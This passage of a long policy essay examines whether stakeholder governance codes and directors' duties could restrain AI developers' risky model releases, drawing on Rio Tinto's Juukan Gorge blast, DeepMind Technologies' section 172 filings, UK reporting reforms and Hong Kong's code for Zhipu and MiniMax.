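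Rio had considered four designs for the mine pit, three of which would have spared the shelters. It chose the fourth to reach another 8 million tonnes of ore, which it valued at about A$135 million, less than 1% of its underlying earnings in 2020. It did not tell the traditional owners about the other three designs. The owners learned of the blast nine days beforehand and asked Rio to stop. By then workers had loaded the explosives, and the company said it could not safely remove them.

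#### What the board knew

Rio's annual report for 2019, published about three months before the blast, was its first under the 2018 UK Code and the first that had to include a section 172(1) statement. Rio also had internal standards on cultural heritage that went beyond the 1972 law, and a reputation as one of the better mining companies in its dealings with Aboriginal people.

Jean-Sébastien Jacques, the chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry that he had not known how significant the shelters were until after they were destroyed. Rio's archaeologists and heritage staff had known for years. Either this knowledge did not reach the people who could have changed the mine plan, or it was not presented to them as something they needed to decide. A company like Microsoft faces the same risk, because its directors also depend on an internal system to bring problems to them.

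#### Pay cuts, then departures

A non-executive director, Michael L'Estrange, led the board's review, which Rio published on 24 August 2020. He attributed the harm to a series of decisions and omissions over many years that fell short of the company's own standards, rather than to a single cause. The board cut Jacques's bonuses by about £2.7 million and cancelled the annual bonuses of two other executives, but did not dismiss anyone.

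Large shareholders thought this was far too lenient. Australian pension funds, including AustralianSuper and HESTA, objected publicly, as did a group of British local-authority funds. Some also questioned whether a board could fairly review its own company's failure. On 11 September, 18 days after the review and 110 days after the blast, Rio announced that Jacques and the two others would leave.

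They left on generous terms and kept share awards from earlier years. Jacques's total reported pay for 2020 was about £7.2 million, more than for 2019. In 2021, shareholders cast more than 60% of their votes against the company's pay report, but the vote was only advisory. The chairman, Simon Thompson, had already said he would step down the following year.

The response was fast and severe for a corporate scandal in which the company had broken no law. The codes contributed to that response. Annual re-election of directors let the funds credibly threaten to vote them out, and the UK Code expects companies to be able to withhold executives' bonuses, so the board had a penalty available. Rio's public commitments also let investors judge it by a higher standard than the 1972 law.

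But the shareholders had the power. The traditional owners had no vote, and their objections before the blast had not stopped it. The pension funds took up their cause for reasons that included their members' opinions, the risk to Rio's future mining permits and the attention of Parliament. At a company whose founder holds most of the votes, the same funds could have complained but could not have removed anyone.

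Changing the law proved harder. Western Australia replaced the 1972 law in 2021, but the government abandoned the new law within weeks of its taking full effect in 2023, after protests from farmers and other landowners. It restored the old law with amendments that allow a new decision when new information about a site emerges.

### Do stakeholder commitments change what companies do?

Two disasters cannot show how many others the codes prevented. If a committee at another food company had a dirty factory cleaned in time, nobody outside the company would have heard about it. Studies of many companies avoid some of this problem, and most of their findings are discouraging.

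#### Company sales

More than thirty American states have constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider employees, communities and others when deciding whether to sell the company. Supporters expected directors to protect people whom a sale might hurt. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita tested that expectation by reading the terms of more than a hundred sales to private equity firms over two decades, all governed by such statutes. Private equity buyers often borrow heavily and cut costs, so employees had reason to want protection.

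The directors negotiated a substantial premium over the market price for shareholders. They also did well for themselves, in many cases, and for executives, many of whom kept their jobs or left with large payments. They obtained very little for anyone else. Hardly any of the agreements limited the buyer's freedom to dismiss staff. Some contained promises about pay and benefits for a transitional period, or about keeping a headquarters where it was, but the people who stood to benefit generally could not enforce them. The three scholars found much the same in a later study of large acquisitions during the Covid pandemic, when many chief executives were talking about their duties to society.

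A sale is a hard test of directors' goodwill because they are about to leave, so they have less reason to care about the company's long-term relationships, and any protection for employees may lower the price. The sample also leaves out boards that turned a buyer away for the employees' sake. Even so, the directors in these deals faced a choice quite like the one in the release example, where they had to weigh a large, immediate gain for shareholders against a possible loss for other people. They almost never gave up any of the gain, although the law allowed them to.

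#### The Business Roundtable

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, announced in a statement with 181 signatories that companies should deliver value to all their stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the signatories' companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said the chief executive had approved it, not the board. A chief executive who expected the statement to change how the company was run would normally have asked the directors first.

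The pair then looked for changes in the companies' documents in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022). Many had updated their governance guidelines since signing, but the updates generally did not improve the position of stakeholders, and most of the guidelines still put shareholders first. Directors' pay remained tied to the share price. When shareholders proposed that companies carry out the statement, most replied that they did not need to change anything.

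This does not prove bad faith, because a company that already treated its employees well could have signed sincerely and changed nothing. However, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compared signatories with other companies in the same industries and found that the signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often. Their comparison is better evidence about which companies sign such statements than about what signing does, but it makes it harder to believe that the signatories changed nothing because they already behaved well.

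#### Explanations nobody checks

Comply or explain depends on shareholders reading the explanations. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud examined 245 large British companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the UK Code rose over the period, but companies that departed from it often gave standard explanations with little detail about their own circumstances. Shareholders seldom seemed to press them for better ones. Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li studied persistent non-compliers among the largest companies and found that investors tolerated departures as long as the shares did well.

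Those studies mostly concern matters that shareholders have their own reasons to care about, such as the independence of directors. Shareholders would have even less reason to challenge a weak explanation about stakeholders from a company that had just made $10 billion from a new model.

#### Evidence on the other side

Caroline Flammer and Aleksandra Kacperczyk studied the same kind of statute as the research on company sales and reached a more favourable result. They compared companies in states that had passed constituency statutes with companies in states that had not yet passed them, and found that the statutes led to more patents and that other inventors cited those patents more often. They attribute this to employees taking more risks with new ideas when directors are free to protect them from short-term pressure.

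The result suggests that a law can affect what happens inside a company even if no one enforces it in court. But states passed several kinds of anti-takeover law around the same time, so the effect of any one of them is hard to isolate. More innovation also doesn't necessarily protect outsiders. At an AI developer, employees who felt free to experiment might produce better safeguards or a more dangerous model.

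### Answering to everyone

In 1932 Adolf Berle, an American law professor, warned against dropping directors' duty to serve shareholders before someone could offer a clear and enforceable duty to replace it. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents American pension funds and other large investors, made the same point about the Business Roundtable's statement: "Accountability to everyone means accountability to no one." It added that the chief executives had proposed no way for other stakeholders to hold a board to account.

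If a director with several objectives can justify almost any decision, nobody can identify a wrong decision and remove the director for making it. Bebchuk and Tallarita add that stakeholder promises may do harm by persuading politicians that regulation is unnecessary.

The Rio Tinto case partly supports the critics, because only shareholders, the one group with a clear legal claim on the board, could force Jacques out. It also counts against the critics, because those shareholders punished the executives mainly for harm the company had done to other people. They could do this because the harm was obvious and photographs of it were on the news. If a board released a dangerous model and was lucky enough to avoid disaster, shareholders would have no such harm to punish.

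#### Mayer's reply

Colin Mayer, an Oxford economist who led the British Academy's research on the future of the corporation, thinks both sides have misunderstood the problem. In a reply to Bebchuk and Tallarita, he argued that the real alternative to shareholder primacy is a company with a stated purpose, which the directors must pursue and by which others can judge them, rather than a board that balances everyone's interests as it sees fit. The British Academy holds that business should produce "profitable solutions to the problems of people and planet", and should not profit from causing such problems.

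Mayer argues that a company should measure the harm it does and deduct the cost of preventing or repairing it before it claims a profit. In the release example, the $10 billion would then not be a true profit, because earning it imposes $20 billion of expected harm on other people, and the board would hold the model back.

Mayer answers the complaint about multiple objectives better than the complaint about enforcement. A precise purpose gives a board one standard to meet, but someone still has to check the company's estimate of the harm and act if the directors ignore it. Mayer would change company law to make directors responsible for the purpose, and would rely on committed long-term owners to support it. Without such owners, a company could adopt an admirable purpose and then interpret it loosely. Directors for and against the release could also both cite a purpose such as bringing the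 benefits of AI to everyone.

#### Slow effects

Another reply is that the critics expect results too soon, because codes work by gradually changing what directors regard as normal. When the Cadbury Report came out in 1992, many British companies had one person as both chairman and chief executive, and audit committees were far from universal. Most big companies now separate the two roles and have an audit committee, without a court having ordered them to.

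There is good evidence that this kind of change affects decisions. Jay Dahya, John McConnell and Nickolaos Travlos followed 460 British companies from before the Cadbury Report until several years after it. Once companies had adopted its main recommendations, which were voluntary, their boards became more likely to replace a chief executive whose results were poor. Stakeholder provisions would be worth having if they also made boards more willing to take unpleasant decisions about danger to the public.

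Cadbury is an imperfect comparison because shareholders already wanted more of what it recommended and could use their votes to insist on it. People who might die in an epidemic cannot put the same steady pressure on a board. King has also had since 1994 to establish its norms in South Africa, and the outbreak still happened there. Supporters can reasonably answer that there might have been more outbreaks without King, though nobody has shown this.

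### When the correction comes too late

A food recall works because the company can find most of the packets and people can throw the rest away. The deaths stopped once the meat left the shops. But withdrawing an AI model would not end an epidemic it had already helped someone start.

Juukan Gorge is the closer parallel because the loss was immediate and permanent. The departures may still have done some good by frightening other mining companies into checking their plans, and several did review sites they had permission to destroy. Punishment after the event can protect the next site this way, but it is much less useful when the first event could kill millions of people, including those who would need to learn from it.

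The prospect of such a punishment would also have little influence on an executive deciding on a launch. Most people would mind losing their job and reputation more than losing a bonus, but a 1-in-1,000 chance weakens that threat just as it weakens the threat of clawback.

Boards could learn from smaller failures before a catastrophe. If safeguards missed a dangerous request but the police caught the person who made it, investors might force out an executive, as they did at Rio Tinto, and other developers might test their models more carefully. This depends on the public finding out, and on the small failure happening before the large one.

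The shelters would probably have survived if someone at Rio Tinto had been required to reopen the mine plan when the 2014 excavation produced new evidence. King V and the UK Code allow an AI developer's board to adopt an equivalent rule but don't require it. Under such a rule, a bad result on a weapons-capability test would cancel the launch date until the directors voted again.

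## Google DeepMind's stakeholder statement and Alphabet's shareholders

Google DeepMind is American-owned, but English law already requires some directors within it to consider people outside the company. The laboratory began in London, where DeepMind Technologies Limited still carries out research. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* dates this private company to September 2010. The company's directors owe the duty in section 172 and publish a yearly statement on how they met it.

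Google DeepMind, a large organisation with staff in London and California, develops the Gemini models. It is easily confused with DeepMind Technologies Limited, a British company with two directors and one share. Another British company, DeepMind Holdings Limited, owns that share and sits below Google LLC, whose ultimate parent is the American company Alphabet. Section 172 binds the two directors but not the people at Google and Alphabet who decide when to release a model.

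### A research contractor

DeepMind sells research and development to the rest of the Alphabet group. In its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, all £1,325 million of turnover comes from other group companies, which pay a fee that includes a profit margin. The report published in 2024 gives figures for 2023 and 2022.

| £ million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | 1,081 | 1,527 | 1,325 |
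| Administration expenses | 1,010 | 1,391 | 1,114 |
| Profit after tax | 61 | 113 | 174 |
| Total assets | 516 | 545 | 687 |
| Academic donations and sponsorships | 9.9 | 14.4 | 3.9 |

Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan were the company's only directors in 2023 and 2024. Neither Demis Hassabis, who ran the laboratory in those years, nor Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs it now, was on the board. So the people who answer for the company under section 172 do not lead its research. Large groups often manage subsidiaries this way, and it is not improper.

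In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. The merger was the biggest reorganisation in the laboratory's history, but the company's two directors reported only that it "had no impact on the operations of the company". That may well be accurate, since the company went on selling research to the same corporate group.

### What the directors wrote

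Alphabet publishes the 2024 statement separately as DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*. It is less than a page long. The table compares its contents with the six matters that section 172 lists.

| Matter in section 172 | What the directors wrote for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Long-term consequences | The company's policies and processes effectively manage its risks |
| Employees | Other Alphabet companies employ the workforce |
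| Suppliers, customers and others | Management informs Alphabet's board, and the company's directors receive the same information |
| Community and environment | The company takes part in the group's initiatives |
| Reputation for high standards | The mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity |
| Fairness between members | Nothing specific, as there is only one member |

The one-sentence entry on employees has a legal consequence. Section 172 requires directors to have regard to the interests of "the company's employees". If other Alphabet companies employ everyone who works for DeepMind Technologies, the researchers who test its models for dangerous capabilities are arguably not its employees. The directors could still consider these researchers' interests, but section 172 would not explicitly mention them.

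Management reports to Alphabet's board on business relationships, research collaborations and compliance, and the directors of the British company then see what that board has seen. Safety test results might count as compliance, though the directors do not mention them. This unusual arrangement leaves the directors badly placed to object to something Alphabet wants, because they hear about their own company through its parent.

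The directors write that stakeholder engagement takes place "at both an operational and Alphabet Group level" because the group is large and has many stakeholders. They do not name any stakeholder or describe any decision that engagement changed. Elsewhere in the accounts, they say they considered their relationships with stakeholders in the company's principal decisions, and refer readers to the review of the business, which covers turnover, expenses and assets but lists no decisions.

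The 2023 and 2024 statements are identical apart from the year and one cross-reference. For details of risk management, the 2023 version refers readers to page 2 of the strategic report. The 2024 version changes this to "note 2", but the report has no numbered notes. The error is trivial, but it suggests that nobody expected many people to read the statement.

The accounts for 2025 were due by 30 September 2026, according to Comptrack's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*.

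#### Three principal risks

The directors described the same three principal risks in 2023 and 2024. The first is the market, where competition is intense and change is continuous. The second is changing law, which could reduce revenue or impose new costs. The third is talent, because the company depends on other group companies to recruit and keep its researchers. The directors explained how they deal with the market risk in one sentence, writing that the company follows "a well-informed risk based approach for decision making". None of the three risks is about harm that an AI model might do to anyone.

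The laboratory's leaders have publicly taken a different view. In May 2023 Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2026 Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* that AI models increasingly help build their successors, and that Google would keep humans overseeing this process because of concerns about losing control (Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026)).

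The directors have a reasonable defence. The law requires them to describe the principal risks facing the company, which is a contractor with customers only in its own group. If a model caused a disaster, the victims would be more likely to seek compensation from the Alphabet companies that had sold it and had the money to pay. On that reading, competition and recruitment are the main threats to DeepMind Technologies, and catastrophic risk belongs in another company's report. However, a catastrophe that ruined Alphabet would also end the subsidiary's only source of income. A 1-in-1,000 chance of that seems at least as important as a new rule on transferring personal data, which the directors do mention.

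The company's auditor, Ernst & Young, had no reason to object. Auditors give an opinion on the financial statements. They also check that the strategic report is consistent with those statements, meets the legal requirements and contains no material misstatement that they know of. They can do this without asking how dangerous the company's research is.

The same accounts are very precise on other subjects. Business travel and commuting produced 7,300 tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2024, and the directors explain why the figure rose. In a separate filing, DeepMind (2026) reported taking an average of 43 days to pay suppliers in the first half of 2026, with 4% of invoices taking 61 days or more. British law requires these numbers but no comparable figures in the section 172(1) statement, which is correspondingly vague. A rule requiring the company to publish the results of its weapons tests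 would probably produce a much more useful document, even if the same two directors signed it.

### The rules that do not apply

DeepMind Technologies has more than £1 billion of turnover, yet it falls outside most of Britain's governance reporting rules. The thresholds below come from the UK government's 2026 consultation paper, *Modernising Corporate Reporting to support long-term economic growth*.

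| Rule | Companies it covers | Why DeepMind Technologies is outside |
|---|---|---|
| UK Corporate Governance Code | Companies in the main London listing category | It is private |
| Governance statement for very large companies | Over 2,000 employees, or turnover over £200 million and total assets over £2 billion | It has no direct employees and £687 million of assets |
| Report on products likely to cause social or environmental harm | Publicly traded companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees | It is private and has no direct employees |
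| Climate-related financial disclosures | The same companies, and others with turnover over £500 million and more than 500 employees | It has no direct employees |

The requirement in the second row is the closest to a corporate governance code. A company over the threshold must report against a code, or explain why it does not and describe its own arrangements. Most choose the Wates Principles, a voluntary code for large private companies. Companies reporting under it explain, among other things, how they manage their principal risks.

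DeepMind Technologies has more than six times the required turnover but only about a third of the required assets. Its assets are small because they are almost entirely money that other group companies and the tax authorities owe it. Its equipment and furniture had a book value of only £176,000 at the end of 2024, so the computers the laboratory uses to train its models are not on this company's balance sheet.

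DeepMind Technologies might meet the employee test if Alphabet arranged its employment contracts differently. In 2024, other Alphabet companies charged it £1,012 million for staff and related costs, or about £506,000 each for 2,000 people. If the average cost per person was lower than that, more than 2,000 people were working for the company, and it would have had to publish a governance statement if it had employed them directly. This is uncertain because pay at AI laboratories is high and the total includes costs other than pay. There is no sign that Alphabet chose this arrangement to avoid reporting, but a company can easily fall outside the rule, intentionally or not, when other companies in its group employ its staff.

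A governance statement might have added little. Under the Wates Principles, the directors would have explained how they manage their principal risks, but they could have chosen the same three risks. The requirement in the third row of the table is closer to what an outsider would want. It covers risks to the environment, employees, society and human rights, and where relevant a company must describe products and services "likely to cause adverse impacts". A model that helps people make biological weapons would seem to qualify, although a company could argue that a 1-in-1,000 chance does not make harm "likely".

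### A company with one share

ClientEarth could ask a court for permission to bring a derivative claim against Shell's directors because it had bought 27 shares in the company. Nobody outside Alphabet's group can do the same at DeepMind Technologies, because its only share belongs to DeepMind Holdings, which Alphabet controls. The only shareholder that could bring such a claim is therefore part of the group whose wishes the directors would have been following.

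English law has a narrow exception to this. In *Universal Project Management Services v Fort Gilkicker* (2013), the High Court held that a member of a parent company can sometimes sue on behalf of its subsidiary if the alleged wrongdoers also control the parent. An Alphabet shareholder using this exception would have to meet that requirement before facing the obstacles that ClientEarth failed to overcome.

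Suppose Google DeepMind had developed the model in the release example. The $10 billion would go to whichever Alphabet company sold access to the model, and DeepMind Technologies would collect its research fee whether or not the launch went ahead. Its net assets were £556 million at the end of 2024, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing them is an expected loss of less than $1 million. Expected harm to other people would still be $20 billion. DeepMind Technologies could therefore gain or lose much less from the launch than the $1 trillion developer in the original example.

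A conscientious director could oppose the launch without obviously harming her own company, since its fee does not depend on the outcome, but she would have almost no leverage. According to the accounts, the group receives and uses the benefit of the research as the company carries it out, so the group would probably already have the model by launch day. The company also relies on a written assurance of financial support from Google LLC. If the director persisted, the sole shareholder could replace her without anyone else's vote.

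Her position would be stronger before the model existed. If the company does research in London that is itself dangerous, for example because someone could steal the results, its directors are responsible for that work under English law. They could refuse to continue it, although they would be refusing the company's only customer.

### The proposal to abolish the statement

The British government's consultation ran from 7 September to 30 November 2026. Ministers want to cut the administrative burden of regulation by 25%, and they argue that annual reports have become long, repetitive and unclear about whom they are for. They say the reports are mainly for investors and creditors, and should contain what those readers need for financial decisions. The government aims to respond within six months of the closing date, by the end of May 2027.

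The proposal would replace the section 172(1) statement with a description of the "resources and relationships" that matter to a company's long-term success, how the company looks after them, and how those relationships affected its decisions. The duty in section 172 itself would stay. The government would also remove the specific requirements to report on the environment, employees, social and community matters, human rights and corruption, including the requirement on products likely to cause harm. Companies would still be expected to cover these subjects where they are financially material.

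In the release example, financial materiality would include only the company's own expected loss, and "relationships" would not cover strangers who might die in an epidemic.

Several of the proposals would affect DeepMind Technologies in particular.

| Proposal or option | Likely effect on DeepMind Technologies |
|---|---|
| Replace the section 172(1) statement | It would describe relationships that matter to its own success |
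| Require strategic reports from listed and large private companies | It would still report |
| Require them only from "very large" companies | It depends on the threshold and on how the law counts employees |
| Require them only from listed companies | It would no longer have to publish a strategic report |
| Move governance reporting to group level | The group's parent is American and has no London listing |

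In October 2025, ministers announced a separate change that would exempt wholly owned subsidiaries from preparing a strategic report if a British parent's consolidated reporting covers them. The UK government's *Annex A* to the consultation sets out the details. DeepMind Technologies would not currently qualify, because only Alphabet, an American company, consolidates its accounts. It might qualify if DeepMind Holdings or another British parent began to publish consolidated reports.

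DeepMind's own statement supports the case for abolition. It repeats the previous year's text, names no decision and would not help anyone judge whether the directors had thought about the public. Outsiders would lose very little information without it. Ministers also have a fair point about group-level reporting, since strategy and risk management usually happen at the top of a group. DeepMind's directors similarly wrote that stakeholder engagement happens partly at Alphabet.

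But the statement is the only document in which directors of a British company inside a frontier developer have to account publicly for how they considered other people. Some people who spoke to the government in 2025 worried that companies would stop reporting on matters that interest a wider range of stakeholders. Investors in a listed company might insist on some of this information anyway, but DeepMind Technologies' only investor is its parent, which can get any information it wants without a published statement.

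The consultation also contains a better model, in its question about whether very large companies should have to report specifically on cyber security. The government suggests they might disclose who is responsible from the boardroom down, how far they use official guidance, and whether they have a plan for responding to an attack. Ministers are considering this rule even though voluntary reporting is already common, with about 85% of listed companies reporting on cyber risk in some form. A similar rule for AI developers could require them to disclose who can stop a release, which outside bodies tested the model, and what the company would do if its safeguards failed. These disclosures would be short and fairly easy to check. The rule would reach DeepMind Technologies only if its threshold counted people who work for a company without being employed by it, as well as its employees.

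### Decisions in California

Alphabet reorganised the laboratory in August 2026, which moved it further from the British company's directors. Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president in Mountain View, California, reporting directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Behind the exit of DeepMind’s CEO* (Nolan, 2026) quotes engineers who saw this as part of a longer shift of power away from London. Google disputes that, and told Nolan that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the changes as concentrating Google's AI leadership at its headquarters.

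Moving managers does not change the law that applies to DeepMind Technologies, but that law will matter less if Google's executives in California make more of the important decisions, because section 172 governs what the company's own directors decide.

The reorganisation followed a period of commercial pressure much like that in the release example. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and three engineers told Nolan that the company had not given enough priority to AI coding. By the end of November Google had released four new Gemini models. Kavukcuoglu described being at the frontier as "priority zero", according to Business Standard. Alphabet expected to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related work in 2026. A manager who wanted another month of testing would be asking a company that had just changed its leadership after a series of delays, though none of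 this shows that Google has released an unsafe model.

#### What Alphabet's directors owe

No stakeholder code or statute binds Alphabet's board, but Delaware law requires its directors to oversee critical risks, a duty lawyers often call the Caremark duty. A shareholder can sue them on the company's behalf for neglecting it.

The public record would help a shareholder argue that catastrophic AI risk is critical at Alphabet. The head of its AI laboratory has spoken about losing control of the technology, and the company is spending more than $200 billion in a year to develop it. Alphabet could reply that its business is much more varied than that of the ice-cream manufacturer in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, where unsafe food obviously threatened everything the company sold. That reply is weak if the risk could destroy all of Alphabet, but it might work for a lesser risk.

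The next issue would be whether Alphabet's board had a system for learning about the danger. DeepMind's statement is slight evidence that it did, since management evidently sends the board information about the laboratory. If that information included safety results and the directors discussed them, the claim would probably fail. If the results never reached the board, the shareholder would have a better case, but she would normally bring it after the company had suffered a loss.

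Alphabet's size could make its directors somewhat more careful than the subsidiary's. Suppose the parent in the release example were worth $4 trillion instead of $1 trillion. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing everything would then have an expected cost of $4 billion, and release would still be worth $6 billion to its shareholders. The company would hold the model back once the added chance of catastrophe passed 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 100 for the smaller company. If it also counted the harm to others in full, the limit would be 1 in 2,400. Because a richer developer has more to lose, self-interest would prevent more of the releases whose expected harm exceeds their benefit, but the most this company could lose is still only a fifth of the harm to everybody else.

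#### Researchers who can leave

Employees may have more influence over Google DeepMind than any shareholder outside the group has over its British company. The directors list talent as one of the three principal risks, and departures in 2026 supported that assessment. John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, announced his departure in August. Staff had also fought publicly with the company over its defence contracts. A laboratory that is struggling to keep its researchers has a strong reason to listen when they object to a launch, which they can do within days.

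This influence comes from the researchers' value to competitors, not from section 172. It would weaken if the laboratory needed fewer researchers, which could happen as AI models do more of the work of building AI. It also depends on what the researchers care about. The engineers who spoke to Nolan complained about defence work, but also about missed deadlines and lost independence, and those who went to Anthropic joined another company that trains frontier models.

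## Tencent, Zhipu and MiniMax under Hong Kong's governance code

Three Chinese developers have to report against a stakeholder governance code, while Alphabet and its British subsidiary do not. Tencent, the games and social media group that makes the Hunyuan models, has been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since 2004. Zhipu listed there on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax a day later. A comply-or-explain code therefore already applies to boards responsible for advanced AI models. All three have published the weights of some of their models.

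### What the exchange requires

Hong Kong's Corporate Governance Code is an appendix to the exchange's listing rules. A company that omits a mandatory disclosure breaches those rules, according to *Corporate Governance Code and Listing Rule Amendments* (2025), a guide by the law firm Charltons. Companies must follow the code's "code provisions" or explain why they haven't, while its "recommended best practices" are voluntary.

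The code makes the board responsible for setting the company's risk appetite, including for environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks. Since July 2025 the board has also had to review the company's risk management and internal controls every year. HKEX, which runs the exchange, calls the review "a substantive governance exercise, not a compliance formality". It covers all material controls, and the company must disclose any significant failings. According to KPMG's *Enhancing Oversight* (2025), companies with a December year-end will first report under the new rules in 2027.

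As under the UK Code, the board in the release example could decide that its safeguards are working as intended even though they miss some dangerous requests. It would then have no failing to disclose.

Hong Kong's code is much less stakeholder-inclusive than King V. Directors act in the company's best interests, and the section on engagement is about shareholders. Under the code, employees, customers and suppliers should have a confidential way to raise concerns with the audit committee, which might help a contractor who had tested a dangerous model. But the code has no equivalent of King V's practices on AI oversight or on responsibility for a company's impact on society.

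A separate ESG Reporting Code covers the interests of other stakeholders in more detail. HKEX's *Appendix 27*, an earlier version, already required the board to state how it oversees ESG issues, "including risks to the issuer's businesses". A company must describe its stakeholder engagement only if it has had any.

The Chartered Governance Institute's *Guidance Note on ESG and Climate Change* (2023) lists the social topics, which include employment, supply chains, product responsibility and community investment. None is specifically about AI. Product responsibility is the closest because it covers health and safety, but one of its standard measures is the percentage of products recalled, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. HKEX (2020) also advised that a company could omit a topic it considered immaterial to its business if it said so.

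Companies find these rules easy to meet. Average compliance with the ESG reporting rules was above 91% in a review the exchange published in 2024, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026).

### What Zhipu disclosed

Zhipu, registered as Knowledge Atlas, published its first ESG report after listing. Its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) contains far more about AI safety than the statement by the directors of DeepMind's British company. An ethics committee reviews models before development and again before launch. A "Blue Team" tests the defences by attacking them, and automated filters check text against more than 500,000 sensitive terms. Zhipu also has a three-tier emergency plan and procedures for retiring a model. It prohibits using its technology in lethal autonomous weapons, and says its filters are meant to prevent terrorist content and cyberattacks.

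A board could use most of these measures to manage the danger in the release example. However, the chapters on products and risk do not discuss biological weapons or how the company might lose control of a model. They include no safety test results and do not specify a level of danger that would stop a launch. They also do not describe any model that the ethics committee delayed or rejected, so an outsider cannot tell whether the committee has ever affected a launch.

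The ethics committee is not one of the board's four standing committees. One of the four, the ESG and Strategy Committee, has three directors who advise on major investments, business plans and serious ESG risks. This could help, because they can consider the dangers of a new model while advising on whether to fund it. But the same directors may end up both recommending a growth plan and assessing its risks.

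Zhipu ranked 22 topics, including "Science and Technology Ethics and AI Security", by their importance to society and to its own finances, an approach close to King V's double materiality. But the company engages the general public mainly through charity work, volunteering, social media and industry forums, which would give people little chance to object to a launch.

The way Zhipu sells its models also limits its controls. Knowledge Atlas' *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* attributes almost 74% of revenue to models installed on customers' own systems. Zhipu has less opportunity to notice misuse or withdraw a model there than on its own servers.

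The same announcement lists 12 risks, including competition, regulation and dependence on suppliers of computing power. None is about harm to other people, although Knowledge Atlas refers readers to its prospectus for a fuller list. The company also gives a formula in which the commercial value of advanced AI equals the "upper bound of intelligence" multiplied by the amount of text customers process, with no deduction for how dangerous a model is.

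### What MiniMax disclosed

MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) does include misuse among its five main risks. The company warns that flaws in its models, or inappropriate use of them by anyone, could damage its reputation, finances and business, and society's acceptance of such products. In the release example, this warning covers the company's own expected loss but not the harm to others.

| Subject | Zhipu | MiniMax |
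|---|---|---|
| Severe misuse | Bans use in autonomous weapons; filters for terrorist content and cyberattacks | A main risk, described by its effect on the company and on acceptance of its products |
| Loss of control | Not discussed in the chapters on products and risk | Not among the five main risks |
| Committee responsible | ESG and Strategy Committee for ESG risks; a separate ethics committee for models | Audit Committee for risk management |
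| Code provisions not followed | None reported by 31 March 2026 | C.2.1, on separating the chairman and chief executive |

Yan Junjie, who founded MiniMax, is its chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. The board explains its departure from C.2.1 by saying that the arrangement gives the company consistent leadership and lets it act quickly, an explanation many companies could give. Tencent's founder, Ma Huateng, is also its chairman and chief executive.

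Two of MiniMax's nine directors lead research on language and visual models, so its board is probably closer to the technical work than the directors of DeepMind's British company are. But those two would be judging releases they had worked towards themselves. The three independent directors are a former investment banker, an accounting professor and a physicist.

Outside shareholders have little power over most of MiniMax's board. The founders hold a special class of shares, which Hong Kong allows to carry up to ten votes each. If MiniMax's carry that many, Yan and his co-founder, Yun Yeyi, have about 78% of the votes on most matters. On a few questions, including the removal of an independent director, the listing rules give every share one vote, so the founders have just over a quarter of the votes. Outside investors could therefore remove the independent directors, who are probably the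 most likely to resist a rushed launch, but not the executives who supported it.

MiniMax also has a committee of independent directors whose job includes checking that the company is run for the benefit of all its shareholders. The exchange requires the committee because founders with extra votes could exploit other investors. It does not require a similar committee to protect people a model might harm.

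MiniMax's defence in a copyright lawsuit shows how it might respond if someone misused one of its models. Disney and other film studios sued it in September 2025 over its video generator, Hailuo AI, which they say copies their characters. MiniMax argues that it did not directly infringe copyright because Hailuo only responds to users' prompts, and it calls Hailuo a general-purpose tool made for lawful uses. Copyright law differs from the law on injuries, but a developer could make much the same argument if a terrorist used its model.

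### A code with nothing to explain

MiniMax had to explain why one person is both chair and chief executive because, under provision C.2.1, those roles should be separate. No provision covers the release of a model that helps people make weapons. A board could set a risk appetite that allows such a release, review its controls and comply with the whole code without having to explain the decision.

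The exchange could change this by adding a provision to its existing code under which an AI developer's board would decide which test results would stop a launch and publish those limits in general terms. A company that refused would have to give its reasons. The limits might be far too lenient and the explanations poor, but investors and journalists would at least know which developers had no limits.

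Such a provision might matter most at smaller companies, which have less to lose. At its offer price of HK$165 a share, MiniMax was worth about $6.6 billion. If a company of that size could earn 1% of its value, or $66 million, by releasing the model in the release example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin would reduce its expected gain by only $6.6 million, to about $59 million. The expected harm to everyone else would still be $20 billion.

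This board would hold the model back if it counted each dollar of harm to outsiders as at least a third of a cent, whereas the $1 trillion company had to count it as more than 45 cents. Even a very weak duty to count that harm for its own sake would therefore change the smaller company's decision, but the Hong Kong code does not impose one. Under Article 20 of China's Company Law, which applies to Zhipu, companies must consider the public interest, but the public has no clear way to enforce this.

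### Chinese regulation

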